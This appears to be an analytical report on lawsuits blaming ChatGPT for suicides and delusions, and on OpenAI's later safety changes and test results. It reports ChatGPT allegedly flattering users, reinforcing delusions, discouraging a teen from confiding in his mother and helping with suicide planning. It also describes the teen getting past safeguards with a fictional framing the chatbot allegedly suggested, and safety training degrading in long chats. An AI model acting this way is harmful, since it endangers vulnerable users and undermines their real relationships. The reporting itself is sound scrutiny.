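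The Raines have a stronger argument here. OpenAI wanted its model to keep talking to suicidal users, and it has since acknowledged that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. There is a reasonable case for continuing to talk to someone in distress, but OpenAI needed safeguards that would work throughout the conversation. The Raines also point out that Adam's use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours in March. That doesn't show that the new rules caused the increase, because his condition was worsening over the same months.

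None of the three versions of OpenAI's written rules allowed ChatGPT to help with a suicide. If the Raines quote the transcripts accurately, the model was breaking those rules. That would support a claim that the product was defective more than a claim that OpenAI deliberately removed the protection.

### OpenAI's answer

In a court filing on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy and said his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In a blog post the same day, OpenAI expressed sympathy and asked people to consider the context. It filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check how either side chose its excerpts.

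OpenAI first argues that Adam was already at risk. He had told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that OpenAI also says he had a history of depression and was taking a medication that could worsen such thoughts. The Raines can hardly dispute the earlier thoughts, since their own complaint quotes Adam as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But they claim that ChatGPT's design was a "substantial factor" in his death, not the only cause, and that can be true even if he was already ill.

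OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The Raines acknowledge some of these referrals but call them perfunctory. Both sides could be right, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still advise a boy not to confide in his mother. OpenAI answers the charge that ChatGPT isolated Adam by saying he told the chatbot that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, and that they had ignored him, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

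OpenAI answers the allegation about methods by saying that Adam also got detailed information elsewhere, including from another AI service and a website. It says he got past ChatGPT's safeguards by pretending his questions were about a fictional character. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave him this idea by offering to help if he was asking for a piece of writing.

Finally, OpenAI relies on its terms of use. In its filing, the company blames "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen’s death*. The terms require users to follow policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, PC Gamer reports. OpenAI has also invoked a limit on its liability, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025).

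OpenAI's argument that the use was unforeseeable looks weak, even if the company had forbidden it. OpenAI had written instructions for conversations with suicidal users before Adam opened up to ChatGPT, and its weekly estimates later showed that such conversations are common.

Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, called OpenAI's answer disturbing. He said the company was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". He also said OpenAI had not addressed the allegations about the rushed launch or ChatGPT's part in Adam's suicidal planning.

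### The wider litigation

Seven more suits followed in California on November 6, 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide or whose deaths the lawyers otherwise attribute to using ChatGPT: Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide at 23 after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Surviving users filed the other three suits: Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks, who had believed for three weeks that he had made a mathematical discovery.

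Two suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The suits allege that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions, including a belief that his mother was spying on him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court. About three weeks later, lawyers for Soelberg's estate filed a federal suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026, the judge refused OpenAI's request to pause the federal case. The defence based on terms of use is also limited in Adams's case, because she was not the user in those conversations.

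The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, coordinated twelve state cases: Raine, the seven November suits, First County Bank's and three others. One court in San Francisco manages them jointly as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP No. 5431), though each plaintiff still has a separate claim. The November plaintiffs had asked for coordination and OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. One likely reason for their opposition is delay, since the order halted all twelve cases until a new judge took over, and OpenAI had already filed its own motion for a stay.

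Later private suits cover a wider range of harm. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A woman who feared her former partner sued in April 2026, and a judge ordered his ChatGPT account to stay blocked temporarily, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. In a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

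State governments have sued too. Florida did so in June 2026, eight more states on October 14 and Texas on October 23. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the eight attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Misleading-marketing claims depend largely on what OpenAI told the public, so the states may have less need to prove what made any one person ill.

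### The undecided legal questions

As of early December 2026, the coordinated cases appear to have no trial date, no settlement, and no ruling on whether the claims are legally valid.

Strict liability applies only to products, and whether ChatGPT is one remains an open question. In the Superior Court of California's *Social Media Cases* (2023), a Los Angeles judge decided that social media platforms are not products, but she let a negligence claim against them go ahead. If the San Francisco court took the same view of ChatGPT, the Raines would lose their two strict liability claims but could still argue that OpenAI was negligent.

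OpenAI might also invoke Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for content that other people provide. The law is hard to apply to ChatGPT, which writes its own replies instead of displaying users' posts as a social network does, although a company could argue that users' prompts and other people's text shape those replies. The Los Angeles judge found that federal immunity did not bar the negligence claim against the social media companies, even though their case for protection was arguably stronger than OpenAI's.

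Character.AI, another chatbot company, used the First Amendment, which protects free speech, as a defence when a mother sued over her teenage son's death. It argued that users have a right to receive what its chatbot writes. Accounts of the ruling differ. The Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring that case and also represents the Raines, wrote that chatbot outputs "are not protected speech". The National Law Review describes a narrower ruling, in which the judge let the company invoke its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Most of the family's claims went ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

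Causation may be the hardest question in the suits about delusions. In their petition for coordination, the November plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", which goes further than the research so far. A civil jury, however, would only have to decide whether ChatGPT was more likely than not a substantial factor in what happened to one person. In Brooks's case, jurors could read his whole conversation with ChatGPT, but they would also have to consider his cannabis use and possible mania.

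## What did OpenAI change, and did it work?

OpenAI has kept changing ChatGPT while the lawsuits are pending. In the company's own tests, the models that replaced GPT-4o flattered users less and responded better to people in crisis. In October 2026, outside testers found that several of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers often failed. Both kinds of test evaluate ChatGPT's behavior and don't measure whether fewer users become ill.

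### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI added break reminders on August 4. A pop-up in long sessions asked whether it was a good time to stop, according to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). One of its two buttons read "Keep chatting", so it was unlikely to stop someone like Brooks, who thought he was dealing with a global emergency. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

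GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o three days later. While training it, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal, which made flattering answers less likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, lists sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better. It also reports that in early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

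Both improvements are large, but they depend on OpenAI's own scoring of sycophancy. The company had trained GPT-5 on such a score, so part of the gain may show only that the model had learned to score well. Moore and colleagues later found sycophancy and delusional content in GPT-5 chat logs too.

OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5, and many users protested. Some had used the models for work, while others wrote as if they had lost a friend. One Reddit user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life" in a post that received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies. He also acknowledged that many people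 used ChatGPT as a sort of therapist or life coach, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

Altman promised on August 8 to bring GPT-4o back, and by August 12 all paying users could choose it again, as the programmer Willison (2025) recorded on his blog. OpenAI had criticised the same model on August 4 for missing signs of delusion. The company also made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases such as "good question". It said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*.

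### Long conversations and the safety router

On August 26, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It conceded that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might give the number of a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. The company also admitted that its filter sometimes underestimated how serious harmful content was.

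Another of OpenAI's examples described a manic user who hasn't slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and strengthen the belief by asking curious questions, which is close to what happened to Brooks. OpenAI promised an update that would bring such a user back to reality by explaining that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommending rest.

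A week later, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI's tests had shown that they follow safety rules more consistently. The Decoder reported that this "safety router" was in use by the time OpenAI released its parental controls at the end of September. A subscriber who had protested to get GPT-4o back could now have another model answer partway through an emotional conversation.

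### The October 2025 scores

OpenAI updated GPT-5 again on October 3 and published test results on October 27. It also revised the Model Spec to state more explicitly that the model should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that might be linked to distress, respond safely to signs of delusion or mania, notice indirect signs of suicide risk, and support users' relationships with other people. OpenAI described these as longstanding goals.

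More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the work. Some wrote ideal answers to train the model, and others rated its answers or advised on OpenAI's approach. OpenAI also trained the model and tracked its progress using detailed guides to good and bad answers.

OpenAI measured the result in three ways. An automated grader scored the new model and its August predecessor on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers to compare the new model with GPT-4o. The company also estimated how often ChatGPT's answers fell short in real use.

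| Area | Acceptable answers in the automated test, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Fall in bad answers compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Estimated fall in bad answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% and 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% and 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% and 97% | 42% | about 80% |

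OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to draw a bad answer, so the failure rates on psychosis and mania, 8% for the new model and 73% for the August version, don't show how often ChatGPT fails users with those symptoms. Hard cases help distinguish between models that would all do well on easy ones, but they can also exaggerate progress. If OpenAI picked conversations because an earlier model had handled them badly, that model was bound to score poorly, and almost any replacement would have looked better.

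The clinicians saw less improvement than the automated grader did. On psychosis and mania, the failure rate measured by the automated grader fell by almost nine-tenths, while the clinicians found 39% fewer bad answers. The grader's figure compares the new model with the first GPT-5, and the clinicians' figure compares it with GPT-4o. OpenAI says GPT-4o handled such emergencies worse than the first GPT-5, so one would expect the clinicians to have found the larger improvement. They may have seen different conversations or been stricter. In roughly a quarter of cases, the clinicians also disagreed with one another about whether an answer was acceptable.

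OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm, which addresses the weakness it had admitted in August. It is less clear that these models would resist a delusion that grew as gradually as Brooks's.

### Parental controls

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced the new settings on September 29. Either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link accounts, and nothing changes until the other person accepts. Linking turns on a filter that reduces graphic content, dangerous viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Only the parent can switch the filter off.

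Parents can also block ChatGPT at set hours, turn off its voice mode, image generation and memory, and keep their child's conversations out of model training. Memory may worsen sycophancy, but it is on by default, according to the help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*.

The alerts resemble a measure the Raines had asked the court to order. OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers checks what it finds. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The parent learns that there may be a serious self-harm concern and gets links to sources of help, but can't read the conversation. OpenAI expects some false alarms and considers them better than not alerting the parent. It has since begun alerting parents when it bans a teenager's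 account over conversations about violence.

Critics quickly pointed out that teenagers could easily avoid these controls. The controls are optional, and parents need their own ChatGPT account, as Consumer Reports noted. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) pointed out on the day of the launch that teenagers can also unlink their accounts. OpenAI tells the parent when this happens, but that doesn't help if the teenager opens a second account without the parent knowing. OpenAI acknowledged that people could get around its safeguards and said it was building a system to detect teenagers without relying on their parents.

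### Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI began using its age-prediction system on January 20, 2026. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and how it is used, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). If the system estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT applies the teenage content limits. OpenAI said it would also choose the safer setting when it was unsure.

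An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager keeps their account, but with the teenage limits. To remove the limits, they must prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults objected to being misjudged and to handing over more personal information to correct the mistake.

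On August 18, 2026, OpenAI combined these protections with study tools and more frequent break reminders in ChatGPT for Teens, which it turns on automatically for users it believes are 13 to 17. It also announced extra parental alerts about eating disorders and a stricter section of the Model Spec for under-18s. Under the new rules, the model should not speak romantically to these users, make them emotionally dependent on it or suggest that it is conscious or can feel, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

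*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* reports that experts who spoke to Engadget wanted extensive independent testing before anyone recommended the product. The Youth AI Safety Institute published the first large test, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, on October 7, 2026. It rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, using the same ones before and after the launch. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role play, but some other protections had got worse.

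The most worrying result is that no alert arrived when testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations produced any alerts, and the institute suspects that the system waits for a history to build up. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a total of two alerts. A working system would not send 450, since one account can produce many prompts about the same crisis, but a parent would reasonably expect to hear about the first explicit mention of suicide.

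ChatGPT also failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. Age prediction left accounts registered to adults in adult mode through many days of testing, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A real teenager's account would give the system more evidence of age, but this result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer setting when in doubt.

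The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, though it says they don't influence its results. It belongs to Common Sense Media, a US organisation that advised OpenAI on the original parental controls, so it was not an obviously hostile tester. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, Tech Times UK reports. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, argued at the launch that teenagers without a safe version would use a less safe one. But *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, told NPR he recommended that teenagers not use it.

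### Protecting adults, or treating them as adults

Parental controls would not have helped Torres, Brooks or Taylor because they were all adults. OpenAI's closest equivalent for adults is Trusted Contact, launched on May 7, 2026. A user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short notice, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. The notice tells the contact that self-harm came up but includes none of the chat, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

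This respects the user's choice, but it protects only people who plan ahead. It also covers only self-harm, so someone who believes he has broken the world's encryption would not trigger it, however ill he was.

OpenAI has also tried to help its models detect danger that builds gradually. In May 2026 it reported on "safety summaries", which give the model context about a user's earlier signs of risk. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI found that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, which could affect how ChatGPT treats a user.

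OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. In its announcement two weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates its following, because OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying users. Given ChatGPT's size, 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them began building their own versions before the removal. OpenAI still offered the model to software developers.

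In the same announcement, OpenAI said that users' fondness for GPT-4o had shaped its successors. People could now choose a "Friendly" style and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. The company promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses" and said it was working towards a version for over-18s based on "treating adults like adults".

Altman has championed this principle and spoken of allowing mature content. In December 2025, another executive, Fidji Simo, expected an "adult mode" in early 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Brings Age Prediction On ChatGPT To Reduce Exposure To Adult Content*. Age prediction is part of the plan because OpenAI can relax the rules for adults more safely if it knows which users are children.

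There is a good case for respecting adults' choices and privacy. Most adults who want a warm chatbot or a dark story are not in danger, and a company that overrides their choices or reports on their conversations intrudes on their lives. In August 2025, OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. But age is a poor guide to who will develop a delusion, and someone who is becoming manic may not see that anything is wrong and can turn up ChatGPT's enthusiasm as easily as anyone else. OpenAI's main safeguard for such users is the safety router, which overrides an adult's choice of model.
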